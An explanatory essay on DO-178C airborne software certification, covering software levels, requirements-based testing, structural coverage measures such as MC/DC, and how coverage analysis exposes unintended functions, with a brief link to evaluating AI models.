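# Requirements-based testing and structural coverage in safety-critical software certification, and what they imply for testing AI

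## How airborne software is approved

Anyone who approves a safety-critical system, meaning one whose failure could kill people, has to decide whether test results alone are enough to trust it. Civil aviation regulators have held for decades that passed tests are not enough for the more critical aircraft software. The developer must write the tests from the software's stated requirements, then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. The practice comes from DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, the current edition of the guidance that makers of civil aircraft equipment normally follow to get their software approved.

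### The document and its legal standing

Two standards bodies jointly issue DO-178C: RTCA (formerly the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics) in the United States and the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE), which publishes the same text as ED-12C. Neither is a regulator, but aviation authorities accept the document as a way to show that software meets the law on airworthiness. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does so in an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which describes "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. The circular is not a regulation, but a company that chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. The European counterpart, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), from the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), takes the same position and adds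 that any alternative must give an equivalent level of software safety.

Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that authorities certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. A company that wants to reuse approved software in a new installation has to review its service history and check that the earlier approval was strict enough for the new use. In the United States, much of the oversight falls to Designated Engineering Representatives, whom the FAA approves but the manufacturers employ. Rushby concedes that this can look like a conflict of interest, and reports the counter-argument that these engineers know their own systems better than an outsider could. The FAA also expects to see, on request, any of the records that DO-178C lists, including the requirements, design description, source code and test results.

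DO-178 appeared in 1982 and a revision, DO-178A, in 1985. Work on DO-178B began in 1989. It was published in December 1992 as a complete rewrite and introduced the five software levels still in use. A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee met from 2005 to 2011 to produce DO-178C, which regulators recognised in 2013. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) reports that the committee was told to keep the objectives independent of any particular technology and to stay compatible with DO-178B where possible. DO-178C is therefore more an update than a new standard, and older accounts of DO-178B remain a good guide to most of it.

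The document is mainly a list of objectives, with suggested activities for meeting them and descriptions of the evidence that would show they have been met. Anyone who uses the document must meet the objectives, but a developer may substitute other activities if the authority agrees.

RTCA sells DO-178C, so the fullest free accounts of it come from NASA and the FAA. The standard itself gives few reasons for its objectives. Some are in a companion document, DO-248C, which contains 84 frequently asked questions, 21 discussion papers and a brief rationale. Holloway and Graydon, who work at NASA, tried to reconstruct the whole argument behind DO-178C for the FAA, and repeatedly found no stated reason why a given set of objectives should be sufficient. They recall that committee members broadly agreed that nearly every objective was needed, but agreed much less on why, and least of all on why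 an objective should apply at one level and not at another. As a precedent, DO-178C is therefore good evidence of what experienced engineers were willing to settle on, but weaker evidence for any one theory of why it works.

### Software levels

The amount of evidence a developer must provide depends on what could happen if the software went wrong. The aircraft maker determines this in a system safety assessment, a separate process with its own guidelines. Its engineers consider how each aircraft function, such as flight control or fuel management, could fail. A function can stop, work incorrectly, or do something unintended, and Rushby notes that the last two are often more serious than the first.

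The engineers sort the resulting failure conditions into five categories of decreasing severity: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no safety effect. American regulations define a catastrophic condition as one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A hazardous condition sharply reduces safety margins or strains the crew so much that they can't be relied on to do their tasks accurately. The worst condition the software could contribute to determines its software level, also called its design assurance level, from A down to E. The table gives the number of objectives at each level, as listed in *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools to the industry. If an objective requires independence, someone other than the item's developer must verify the item.

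| Software level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

The largest step is between levels D and C. At level D, the developer tests the finished program against its high-level requirements and does not have to analyze how much of the code the tests reached. The FAA does not count the source code as part of the approved design data at that level. Aviation therefore accepts something close to input-output evaluation, which judges a system only by its responses to inputs, but only where the worst outcome is minor, and it still requires planning, configuration control and quality assurance. From level C upwards, the detailed design and the code are also scrutinized. Level A adds only two objectives to level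 B, along with more independence and a stricter coverage measure. Holloway and Graydon classify everything that level A adds as a matter of confidence, because it requires stronger evidence for the properties the software already needed rather than any new property.

Regulators also attach rough probabilities to the categories. For a catastrophic failure condition the figure is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour, and Rushby gives one derivation of it. Suppose that a fleet has 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years. Together they accumulate about 10⁷ flight hours. If each aircraft carries 10 systems, and each system has 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, there are 100 such conditions in all. For the fleet to expect no more than about one catastrophic failure in its whole life, each condition can have a probability of at most

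1 / (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

None of the software objectives measures a failure rate like this. Level A differs from level C only in that the developer does more work to show that the program is correct. Rushby calls this a conundrum, since it is not obvious how more evidence of correctness leads to a lower failure rate.

### From system requirements to object code

The evidence covers several stages of development, each more detailed than the last. The aircraft maker allocates some of the system requirements to software, and the developers write high-level requirements from these. George Romanski, a member of the DO-178C committee who runs a verification company, describes high-level requirements in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment* (2014) as the intended behaviour of the software at its boundary with the system. The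 developers then make design decisions to turn the high-level requirements into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write source code directly from them. A compiler translates the source code into executable object code, the machine instructions that run on the aircraft, and may insert instructions that no programmer wrote.

Some programs also read parameter data items, which are loaded separately from the code and change what the software does. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists these among the new concepts in DO-178C, which has a section on how to verify them.

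At each stage, the developers check the new product against the one above it. For example, reviewers check whether the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and are accurate and consistent. Much of this checking is reading and analysis. Testing comes last, when the developers run the object code on test cases drawn from the requirements.

Two competent engineers may write different code for the same requirement. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, a NASA guide by Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), gives the example of a low-level requirement to set x to twice the input y, which a programmer could code as 2 × y, y + y, or y ÷ 0.5. Another example is a requirement to monitor a stop light. One programmer might record red as on when the red lamp is lit, and another when neither green nor yellow is lit. The guide treats the two versions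 as equivalent, which is correct as long as exactly one lamp is always lit, but they give different results if every lamp goes dark. A tester who works from the requirement may not know which version the programmer chose.

Traceability is the written record of how the items in this chain correspond. An auditor can use it to trace a system requirement to the lower-level requirements, code and tests that correspond to it, or to trace a piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it. The links are rarely one to one. Romanski says several low-level requirements may implement one high-level requirement, and one low-level requirement may help implement several high-level ones. Auditors kept asking his company to explain such relationships, so it began writing a commentary for every link that was not obvious and reviewing the commentaries in the same way as the requirements.

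Some requirements arise from a design choice and do not trace directly to a higher-level requirement. DO-178C calls these derived requirements. For example, if a designer decides to hold sensor readings in a fixed block of memory, the software needs a rule for what to do when the block is full, although no system requirement mentions the block. Derived requirements are normal in any program of real size. The people who assessed the aircraft's hazards could not have considered them, so the developers must send them back to the safety assessors. If nobody writes a derived requirement down, the assessors will not see it, and the testers will probably miss it too because they have nothing from which to write a test.

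Software engineers often divide tests into black-box tests, designed without looking at the code, and white-box tests, designed with the code in view. DO-178B uses neither term. Hayhurst and colleagues also avoid them, arguing that they, and "white-box" in particular, "tend to obscure the necessary connection to requirements". Under DO-178B and DO-178C, a test must take its expected result from a requirement, even if it covers one small routine and was written by an engineer who knows the code well. After running the tests, the developer measures how much of the code they exercised.

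### Correct software and safe software

All this work establishes whether the software does what its requirements call for. DO-178C leaves the question of whether they are the right requirements to the system safety assessment. Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* spells out the reasoning, which DO-178C only implies. If the requirements already include everything necessary for an adequate level of safety, then software that meets all of them is adequately safe. Holloway accepts that this inference does not hold in general, and that critics who say DO-178C is not a safety standard are strictly right. *Formal Methods and DO-178C* (2012), a slide deck by engineers at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, makes the same point more bluntly, calling DO-178B "primarily a quality document, not safety".

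The inference fails if the safety assessment supplies the wrong inputs. When the requirements overlook a hazard, or call for something dangerous, a developer who follows DO-178C faithfully will correctly implement bad requirements. When the assessors set the software level too low, the developer does less checking and is more likely to miss a critical error. In 2011 and 2012, Rushby and Holloway wrote that no fatal airliner crash had been attributed to a software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The function was designed to rely on one sensor, and a test written from its requirements would have passed.

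Holloway and Graydon think people in airborne software understand this dependence well, but they are less sure about other fields. They warn that DO-178C would not work well as the only guidance where software developers usually write their own requirements.

A modern AI model learns its behaviour from data during training, rather than having it written line by line from requirements. The behaviour is stored in numerical values called weights. Developers and outside testers judge such models mostly by evaluations, in which they give the model tasks and score its responses.

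## Why tests written from requirements can miss unintended functions

A test case in DO-178C consists of inputs, the conditions under which the software runs, and an expected result. In requirements-based testing, engineers write all three from the software's requirements, then compare the expected result with what the software does. They may test one small routine, several components working together, or the finished program on the aircraft's own computer. These tests show whether the software does what its requirements call for, but they are much weaker evidence that it does nothing else.

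### How a requirement becomes a set of tests

Test cases come in two kinds. Normal-range cases use valid inputs, and robustness cases use invalid inputs and abnormal conditions.

Testers cannot try every valid number, so DO-178C relies on equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs chosen so that testing one member is as good as testing any other. The tester picks a value from each class and adds the boundary values, where one class ends and the next begins. To make "as good as" precise, Cantone (2020) proposed in *Equivalence Class Testing*, a short report for the US Navy, that two inputs are equivalent when they make the program follow the same path through its code.

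This definition is hard to apply when working from requirements, because the paths are in the code. If the code contains a branch that the requirement does not mention, what looks like one class is really two, and the tester may sample only one. Even when inputs share a path, testing one may not reveal an error that another would. Suppose the requirement is to double y and the programmer has written y × y. The inputs 2 and 3 follow the same path, but 2 gives the right answer by accident and 3 gives the wrong one.

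In robustness testing, testers deliberately try to make the software fail. *DesCert* (2022) reproduces some of the criteria for these tests. If a program calculates how many times to repeat a loop, the tester tries to force a count outside the permitted range. For filters, delays and other functions that depend on time, the tester checks the protection against numbers growing too large for the computer to store. Some developers who used DO-178B treated robustness tests as extras that didn't need to be based on requirements. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a guide to the changes between the two editions, DO-178C states that these tests must also come from requirements. If no requirement covers a bad sensor reading, someone has to write that requirement before the tester can know what counts as a pass.

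Reviewers then carry out requirements coverage analysis, checking that every requirement has test cases and that those cases meet the criteria for normal-range and robustness testing. This applies to high-level requirements at levels A to D and to low-level requirements at levels A to C. The method is attractive because a list of requirements is finite, so a team can finish testing it, whereas it can almost never test every possible input.

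### What full requirements coverage leaves out

Hayhurst and colleagues give three reasons why a set of tests can cover every requirement and still not test the software thoroughly.

- The requirements and design description may not describe everything the executable code does. If programmers fail to record a derived requirement, for example, the coverage analysis still comes out complete, because the list it checks against is itself incomplete.
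- The requirements may be too coarse. A single requirement to convert a heading into a compass point might lead to eight separate branches of code, and a tester could satisfy it without visiting all eight.
- Tests written from requirements cannot confirm that the code contains nothing extra.

An unintended function is something the software does that no requirement calls for. It can arise without malice or even carelessness. NASA's *Dead Code Exclusion*, a page in the agency's software engineering handbook, describes how such code builds up in spacecraft. Teams reuse software from earlier missions and inherit features that the new mission does not need. They also leave in test features, such as a command that deliberately corrupts memory so that engineers can check the error correction. A mission has to verify only its own requirements, so its tests typically don't cover these leftover features.

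### A braking rule with a leftover branch

A small invented example shows how this happens. A ground vehicle has a sensor that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle. It reports the distance in thousandths of a millimetre as a 32-bit whole number, which can take any of 4,294,967,296 values and so reaches about 4.3 kilometres. The requirement reads: "If the distance is 50 metres or less, the brake shall be on. Otherwise it shall be off." The programmer writes:

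```
1   brake := off
2   if distance <= 50000000 then
3       brake := on
4   if distance = 12345678 then
5       brake := off
```

Lines 4 and 5 are left over from the workshop, where the programmer typed 12345678 to release the brake by hand. They now release the brake when the obstacle is 12.345678 metres away.

A careful tester working from the requirement picks 0, 25,000,000, 49,999,999, 50,000,000, 50,000,001 and 4,294,967,295, which include both ends of the range and both sides of the boundary. The requirement defines a result for every 32-bit number, so there are no invalid distances to test. All six tests pass, and the requirement is fully covered.

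More tests of the same kind help very little. If the tester sends a million distances chosen at random from the whole range, the probability of hitting the leftover value at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/2³²)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.00023,

or about 0.02%. If the tester draws only from distances at which the brake should be on, the figure rises to about 2%. Trying all 4.3 billion values would certainly work, and at a thousand tests a second it would take 50 days. But if the branch depended on one particular pair of 32-bit inputs, the same approach would take more than 500 million years. The low odds are not much comfort in service either, since a sensor stuck at the wrong number would keep the brake off, and anyone who knew the number could send it on purpose.

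Running the original six tests with a coverage tool reveals the branch. The tool records which statements ran, and its report shows that four of the five did and line 5 did not. It does not detect that line 5 is dangerous, but an engineer who sees that no test reached the line can then ask which requirement it serves.

### The argument in FAQ 43

The official reasoning is in DO-248C, the companion document to DO-178C, under frequently asked question 43: "What is the intent of structural coverage analysis?" Hayhurst and colleagues reprint the answer from an earlier edition. It runs roughly as follows:

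1. Requirements-based tests, together with a check that they cover the requirements, provide evidence that the software performs its intended functions.
2. They cannot provide complete evidence about unintended functions, because code with no link to a requirement may never run during the tests.
3. Unintended functions could affect safety, so the developer has to do something more.
4. Structural coverage analysis is a technically feasible way to do it, because it reveals code that the tests did not exercise.
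5. If the tests show that the intended functions work, and the analysis shows that all the code is reachable and adequately tested, the two together give more confidence that there are no unintended functions.

The FAQ lists three purposes for the analysis: to provide evidence that the developer verified the code structure to the degree its software level requires, to support a demonstration that unintended functions are absent, and to establish how thorough the requirements-based testing was. Holloway points out that DO-178C itself explicitly mentions only the last. The first purpose nearly restates the rule, so most of the independent justification comes from the other two. In the interview with Electronic Design, Romanski adds a practical reason. Testing could go on forever, so the industry needed an agreed stopping point and based it on coverage.

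The conclusion in step 5 is greater confidence, not proof, because the argument works only if an unintended function has some code of its own that the tests don't run. A note to the FAQ also defines "exercised" more strictly than a coverage tool can check. A line counts only if it has been run and someone has compared its behaviour with the requirement it traces to. If a test happened to send 12345678 without checking the brake, the coverage report would mark line 5 as covered even though the test had not shown that the line does what it should.

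### What engineers do with code that never ran

When tests leave a line of code unexecuted, engineers have to find out why, and DO-178C lists several possible reasons. The tests may be inadequate, in which case the engineers write more tests from the existing requirements. The requirements may be incomplete, in which case they correct the requirements and test against them. The line may be dead code, which is there by mistake and cannot run, and they should remove it. Or it may be deactivated code, which someone included on purpose but which should not run in this configuration, such as an option for another aircraft model. Deactivated code must trace to requirements, and the developer has to show that nothing can switch it on by accident.

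Line 5 of the braking rule fits none of these neatly under DO-178B, because it is an error that can be executed. According to the 2012 guide to the changes, DO-178C introduced a wider term, extraneous code, for code that results from an error, whether or not it can be executed. The remedy is normally still to remove the code.

*Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) notes that a gap in structural coverage may mean that testers forgot a case, that programmers built something nobody needed, or that the requirement was too vague to describe the feature. The coverage report looks the same in each case, so finding the cause takes judgement, and the paper proposes tools to help. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) takes the narrower view that once reviewers have confirmed that the tests cover the requirements, remaining gaps point to missing requirements or unspecified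 behaviour. This follows only if the reviewers were right about the tests.

*Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) gives a recent example from a project that aimed at level B. In the file that determined the avoidance manoeuvre, the developers' tests reached 62% statement coverage and 39% decision coverage. The unexecuted code included support functions that Simulink, a tool that turns engineering diagrams into source code, had added. One was rtIsNaNF, whose name suggests that it checks for values that are not valid numbers. It is probably harmless and may be useful, but a tester working only from the collision avoidance requirements would have had no reason to call it.

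### Why tests written from the code do not count

An engineer who finds a gap like this could read the code, work out which input would reach the unexecuted line, and write a test that sends it. This is called structural testing. DO-178A required it in 1985 without defining which type or how much. DO-178B dropped the requirement, and FAQ 44 explains why structural testing cannot replace tests written from requirements.

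The main danger, as the braking rule shows, is that an engineer will take a test's expected result from the code. The engineer sees that line 5 never ran, finds the number 12345678 in line 4, and writes a test that sends it. The test needs an expected result, so the engineer reads the code and records "off". The test passes and coverage reaches 100%, but the leftover branch is still there, and the passed test makes it look correct. FAQ 44 calls it "a natural tendency" to treat the output of the code as the expected result. If the engineer had used the requirement, the expected result at 12.3 metres would have been "on", and the test would have failed.

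Structural testing also cannot find a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement. Suppose the vehicle should sound a horn when it brakes, but nobody has written the code for it. Every existing line can run and pass its test without revealing that the horn is missing. FAQ 44 adds that tests based on the code may miss even simple coding errors, because the tester judges the result against the faulty code itself.

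According to the 2012 guide, DO-178C added text to make clear that only requirements-based tests count towards structural coverage, and removed a note that seemed to tie the number of test cases to the coverage measure. But its definition of a test case still lists exercising "a particular program path" as a possible objective, and some people in the industry worried that this permitted structural testing. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* (2022), an informal paper from a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group, rejects that reading and states that test cases at all levels, A to D, should come from requirements.

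### Which method finds which fault

Unintended functions are only one kind of fault, and coverage is a poor way to find most of the others. Suppose the programmer deletes lines 4 and 5 but types 40000000 instead of 50000000 in line 2. The brake now comes on ten metres too late. The six tests catch this because the brake is off at 50,000,000, where it is required to be on. The coverage report doesn't reveal the error, because every remaining statement ran and the decision came out both ways, as they would have with the correct number. If a tester had tried only 10 metres and 100 metres, both tests would have passed and coverage would still have been 100%.

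Hayhurst and colleagues give a similar example of a requirement to check whether x is at most 5,000. Tests at −30,000 and 30,000 satisfy even MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in DO-178C, but they would also pass if the programmer had written 500 instead of 5,000. Tests at 5,000 and 5,001 would catch that mistake, but they would still pass if the programmer had written "equal to 5,000" instead of "at most 5,000".

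Coverage analysis sometimes reveals a coding error indirectly. In another of their examples, the requirement is that A must be true and exactly one of B and C must be true, but the programmer types B in place of A. Four approved tests all pass, and together they make the decision come out both true and false. MC/DC analysis still finds a gap, because the tests do not show the effect of every condition in the faulty code. When the engineer writes another test from the requirement, such as A true, B false and C true, the required result is true but the code returns false.

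The table sets out five kinds of fault, using variations on the braking rule.

| Fault | Example | Requirements-based tests | Structural coverage analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended function | The brake comes off at one particular distance | Find it only by luck | Finds it if it has code that the tests never ran |
| Coding error | The code has 40 metres, the requirement has 50 | Find it if the test values are well chosen | Seldom finds it |
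| Requirement not implemented | Nobody wrote the code for the horn | Find it | Cannot find it |
| Missing requirement | No requirement covers a failed sensor | Cannot find it | Finds it only if a programmer wrote code for the case anyway |
| Wrong requirement | The requirement has 50 metres, but the vehicle needs 80 to stop | Cannot find it | Cannot find it |

For the last two rows, aviation relies mostly on reviews of the requirements and on the separate safety assessment. Reviews can also catch unintended functions. A reviewer who tried to trace line 5 to a requirement would find none, and coverage analysis is partly a check on whether anyone did that tracing properly.

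Even for unintended functions, much depends on how the programmer happened to write them. The leftover branch could have been an extra condition in line 2:

```
if distance <= 50000000 and distance /= 12345678 then
```

Here "/=" means "is not equal to". The vehicle behaves as before, and the brake still comes off at 12.345678 metres. But the six tests now run every statement and take the decision both ways, which is all the statement and decision coverage that DO-178C requires at levels C and B. Only MC/DC shows a gap, because no test has made the added condition false. If the programmer had instead put the exception in a table of numbers that the code looks up, there would be no extra condition to test, and coverage could be complete by all three measures.

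## From statement coverage to MC/DC

Code coverage measures differ mainly in how they treat true-or-false logic. DO-178B and DO-178C describe this logic in terms of conditions and decisions. A condition is a true-or-false expression with no "and", "or" or "not" inside it. A decision is a whole true-or-false expression, either a single condition or several joined by logical operators. For example, "The obstacle is within 50 metres and the sensor is working" is one decision with two conditions.

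### What each measure can tell apart

Statement coverage is complete when the tests have run every executable statement. Hayhurst and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a short program that applies two rules in turn. The first rule divides z by x if x is more than 1 and y is zero. The second adds 1 to z if z is now 2 or y is more than 1. One test, starting with x = 2, y = 0 and z = 4, triggers both rules and so runs every statement. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and" in the first rule, the test would still give the same answer. Hayhurst and colleagues quote Glenford Myers, author of an early software testing textbook, as calling statement coverage "so weak that it is generally considered useless", and they treat it as a bare minimum.

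The decision (A or B) shows what the stricter measures add. Two conditions have four combinations of values, so there are 16 possible rules for turning A and B into a result. Each test of a new combination eliminates half of the remaining rules. In the table, TF means a test with A true and B false. The last column lists the wrong rules that would pass the example tests.

| Measure | What the tests must do | Example tests | Wrong rules that would pass |
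|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every executable statement | TF | Seven, including "A" and "always true" |
| Decision coverage | Use every entry and exit point, and make every decision come out true and false | TF, FF | "A", "A and not B", "exactly one of A and B" |
| Condition coverage | Make every condition true and false | TF, FT | "Always true", "not both", "exactly one of A and B" |
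| Condition/decision coverage | Meet both of the two requirements above | TT, FF | "A", "B", "A and B" |
| MC/DC | Meet condition/decision coverage, and show that each condition can change the outcome by itself | TF, FT, FF | "Exactly one of A and B" |
| Multiple condition coverage | Run every combination of conditions | TT, TF, FT, FF | None |

The two example tests for condition coverage never make the decision false, so they don't achieve decision coverage, even though condition coverage sounds stricter. Condition/decision coverage fixes that, but its example tests would give the same results if a programmer wrote "and" instead of "or", which is an easy mistake. MC/DC needs one more test. Only A changes between TF and FF, only B changes between FT and FF, and the outcome changes in both cases. The one wrong rule these tests would miss differs from (A or B) only when both conditions are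 true, a case that MC/DC does not require for this decision.

In *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage (MCDC)*, a study for the FAA, Boeing engineer Chilenski (2001) explains what a gap in each coverage measure reveals about the requirements-based tests. If a statement never ran, the testers overlooked something the program does. If a decision came out only one way, they overlooked a case the developers thought worth handling separately. If no test showed the effect of a condition, they overlooked the situations where that condition alone determines how the system responds. He regards coverage chiefly as a check on the testing process and only secondarily as a way to find errors in the product.

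DO-178C adopts three of the six measures and adds two related checks.

| Required by DO-178C | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Decision coverage | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| MC/DC | Yes | No | No | No |
| Analysis of whether tests exercised the links between components | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Verification of machine code that does not trace to the source | Yes | No | No | No |

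### A worked example with four conditions

Suppose a vault opens when at least one of two guards, A and B, and at least one of two managers, C and D, turn their keys. The decision is (A or B) and (C or D). Hayhurst and colleagues use this expression to show the standard method, which starts from a table of all 16 combinations. The table's last four columns, one for each condition, show which tests can be paired to demonstrate that condition's effect.

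| Test | A | B | C | D | Opens? | Partner for A | Partner for B | Partner for C | Partner for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | F | F | F | F | | | | |
| 2 | F | F | F | T | F | 10 | 6 | | |
| 3 | F | F | T | F | F | 11 | 7 | | |
| 4 | F | F | T | T | F | 12 | 8 | | |
| 5 | F | T | F | F | F | | | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | F | T | F | T | T | | 2 | | 5 |
| 7 | F | T | T | F | T | | 3 | 5 | |
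| 8 | F | T | T | T | T | | 4 | | |
| 9 | T | F | F | F | F | | | 11 | 10 |
| 10 | T | F | F | T | T | 2 | | | 9 |
| 11 | T | F | T | F | T | 3 | | 9 | |
| 12 | T | F | T | T | T | 4 | | | |
| 13 | T | T | F | F | F | | | 15 | 14 |
| 14 | T | T | F | T | T | | | | 13 |
| 15 | T | T | T | F | T | | | 13 | |
| 16 | T | T | T | T | T | | | | |

Two tests form an independence pair for a condition if that condition changes between them, the other conditions stay the same, and the outcome changes. Tests 2 and 10 are a pair for A. In test 2, only manager D turns a key, and the vault stays shut; in test 10, guard A turns one too, and the vault opens. Tests 1 and 9 also differ only in A, but they are not a pair, because no manager turns a key in either test and the vault stays shut in both.

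MC/DC requires one pair of tests for each condition. Tests 2, 5, 6, 7 and 10 are enough: 2 and 10 for A, 2 and 6 for B, 5 and 7 for C, and 5 and 6 for D. Five tests can make up four pairs because tests 2, 5 and 6 each belong to two.

No smaller set would work with pairs of this kind. We can represent each test as a dot and draw a line between the two tests of each chosen pair. Each of the four lines represents a change in a different condition. The lines cannot form a loop, because returning to the starting test would mean undoing every change, and no two lines change the same condition. Four lines without a loop need at least five dots. By the same reasoning, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests.

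The five tests leave 11 of the 16 combinations untested. If the programmer had mistakenly required exactly one guard and exactly one manager to turn their keys, all five tests would still pass, but the vault would stay shut whenever both guards turned theirs.

### Why DO-178C does not require every combination

Multiple condition coverage would catch that mistake. Hayhurst and colleagues repeat a "legend" that some people once wanted to require it for level A software. The trouble is that n independent inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. For 36 inputs, at 100 tests a second, the time needed is

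2³⁶ ÷ 100 ≈ 687 million seconds, or about 22 years.

A printed report with one line per test would make a stack of paper almost 68 miles high. MC/DC needs 37 tests in a typical case, which would take under half a second to run at the same rate.

Decisions of that size are rare. Chilenski counted the conditions in every logical expression in five level A avionics units, taken from two airplane models in 1995.

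| Conditions in the expression | Number of expressions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16,491 |
| 2 | 2,262 |
| 3 | 685 |
| 4 | 391 |
| 5 | 131 |
| 6–10 | 219 |
| 11–15 | 35 |
| 16–20 | 36 |
| 21–35 | 4 |
| 36–76 | 2 |

About 98.5% of the 20,256 expressions have five conditions or fewer, so at most 32 combinations each. Testing every combination would be feasible for most of them, and the argument against requiring this for every expression depends on the few large ones. Machine time also understates the effort. The 65,536 combinations for a decision with 16 independent inputs would run in 11 minutes, but someone would have to determine the expected result for each one from the requirements.

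Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, made the case for MC/DC as a compromise, intended to keep many of the benefits of testing every combination of conditions while the number of tests would grow only linearly with the number of conditions. However, *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports a 1999 industry survey in which more than 75% of respondents called the requirement difficult to meet, and 74% called its cost substantial or nearly prohibitive.

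### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

DO-178B says that a tester shows the effect of a condition "by varying just that condition while holding fixed all other possible conditions". Engineers call this unique-cause MC/DC, and the vault example uses it. A tester can't do this for an input that appears twice in a decision. For example, (A and B) or (A and C) has three inputs but four conditions, because DO-178B counts each appearance of A separately, and changing the first A also changes the second.

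Chilenski calculated how often this could matter in theory. With five inputs, about 4.29 billion rules are possible, and nearly all of them depend on all five. A programmer can write only 19,286 of those with each input appearing just once. But people do not write rules at random, and after examining the avionics code, he concluded that the problem may be smaller than some critics had claimed.

Masking MC/DC solves the problem by allowing other conditions to change if they cannot affect the outcome. A false input to an "and" hides, or masks, the other input, and a true input to an "or" does the same. To show the effect of the first A in (A and B) or (A and C), the tester sets B true and C false, then changes A. Both appearances of A change, but the false C masks the second.

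Masking also gives testers more pairs to choose from. In the vault example, test 2 can pair only with test 10 to show the effect of A under the unique-cause rule. Under masking it can pair with 10, 11 or 12, because it does not matter which manager turns a key as long as one does. The extra pairs can reduce the number of tests needed below n + 1. For the vault, tests 2, 5, 6 and 11 satisfy masking MC/DC, so four tests are enough instead of five.

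Certification authorities' software specialists agreed in February 2001 that masking MC/DC should be acceptable. Chilenski recommended it over both unique-cause MC/DC and a hybrid that permits masking only for repeated or otherwise linked conditions. He argued that tests written from requirements are more likely to satisfy masking MC/DC because it accepts more test pairs. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B*, the revised definition in DO-178C officially permits masking.

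### Splitting one decision into two

The amount of testing that MC/DC demands depends on how the programmer lays out the logic. Hayhurst and colleagues demonstrate this with a decision that is easier to follow with names in place of their letters. A smoke alarm should sound when either of two detectors finds smoke and the system is armed. The programmer can write one statement:

```
alarm := (detector_1 or detector_2) and armed;
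```

or two that do the same thing:

```
smoke := detector_1 or detector_2;
alarm := smoke and armed;
```

Suppose we run three tests. In the first, only detector 1 finds smoke and the system is armed. In the second, only detector 2 finds smoke and the system is not armed. In the third, neither finds smoke and the system is armed. These tests satisfy MC/DC for each line of the two-line version but not for the single statement, because none of them shows that detector 2 can sound the alarm. The single statement needs a fourth test, in which only detector 2 finds smoke and the system is armed.

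Some companies weakened the rule further by taking "decision" to mean only a branch point, such as an "if" statement, and ignoring logic in assignments like those above. If the next line is "if alarm then sound the siren", this reading requires only that alarm be true once and false once. The first and third tests would satisfy it, even though detector 2 finds smoke in neither.

The Certification Authorities Software Team's *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage (MC/DC)* (2002) rejects this reading. The position paper, coordinated by specialists from American, European and Canadian authorities, warns that programmers could escape MC/DC altogether by moving all their logic into assignments. It recommends applying the literal definition to every true-or-false expression, wherever it appears, and claims that MC/DC will then address the logic "no matter how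 the logic is distributed". This is true in that every expression is analysed, but under the literal definition the two-line alarm still needs one test fewer than the one-line alarm.

The paper says that even members of the committee that wrote DO-178B disagreed about what "decision" meant. Companies that make coverage tools had to settle such questions for themselves. In *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study*, Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues (2007) identified 31 commercial tools and ten points of interpretation that could affect their results. They wrote a prototype set of checks, ran it on three of the tools, and found anomalies in all three. A report of 100% MC/DC therefore needs some evidence that the tool measured the right thing.

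### Links between components and compiled code

A team can cover every line of two components without testing them together. Suppose one component calculates airspeed in knots and another expects it in metres per second. Both can pass their tests with full MC/DC if the testers give each one made-up values in its own units. DO-178C addresses this through analysis of data coupling, where one component depends on data from another, and control coupling, where one component affects whether or how another runs.

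At levels A to C, the developer must analyze whether the requirements-based tests exercised these links. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* stresses that this analysis assesses the tests. The developer checks the correctness of the links separately, when reviewing the design and source code.

A similar gap exists between the source code that engineers read and the object code that the aircraft runs. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate by Boris Beizer, a writer on software testing, that tests covering every source statement in logic-heavy code might cover 75% or less of the object code. DO-178C lets the developer measure coverage on either form. At level A, the developer must also find any object code that does not trace directly to the source and verify that it is correct.

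Morton's *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, a paper from the tool vendor LDRA, gives the example of array checks. A programmer writes a line that reads the tenth item in a list, and the compiler adds instructions that check whether the list has a tenth item. Those instructions contain a branch that is not in the source code. DO-178B already required such code to be verified, but only in its text. DO-178C also lists the requirement in its table of objectives, without saying what form the verification should take. One accepted approach is to study a compiler once and catalogue the extra code it generates, as AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* does for one of its own compilers.

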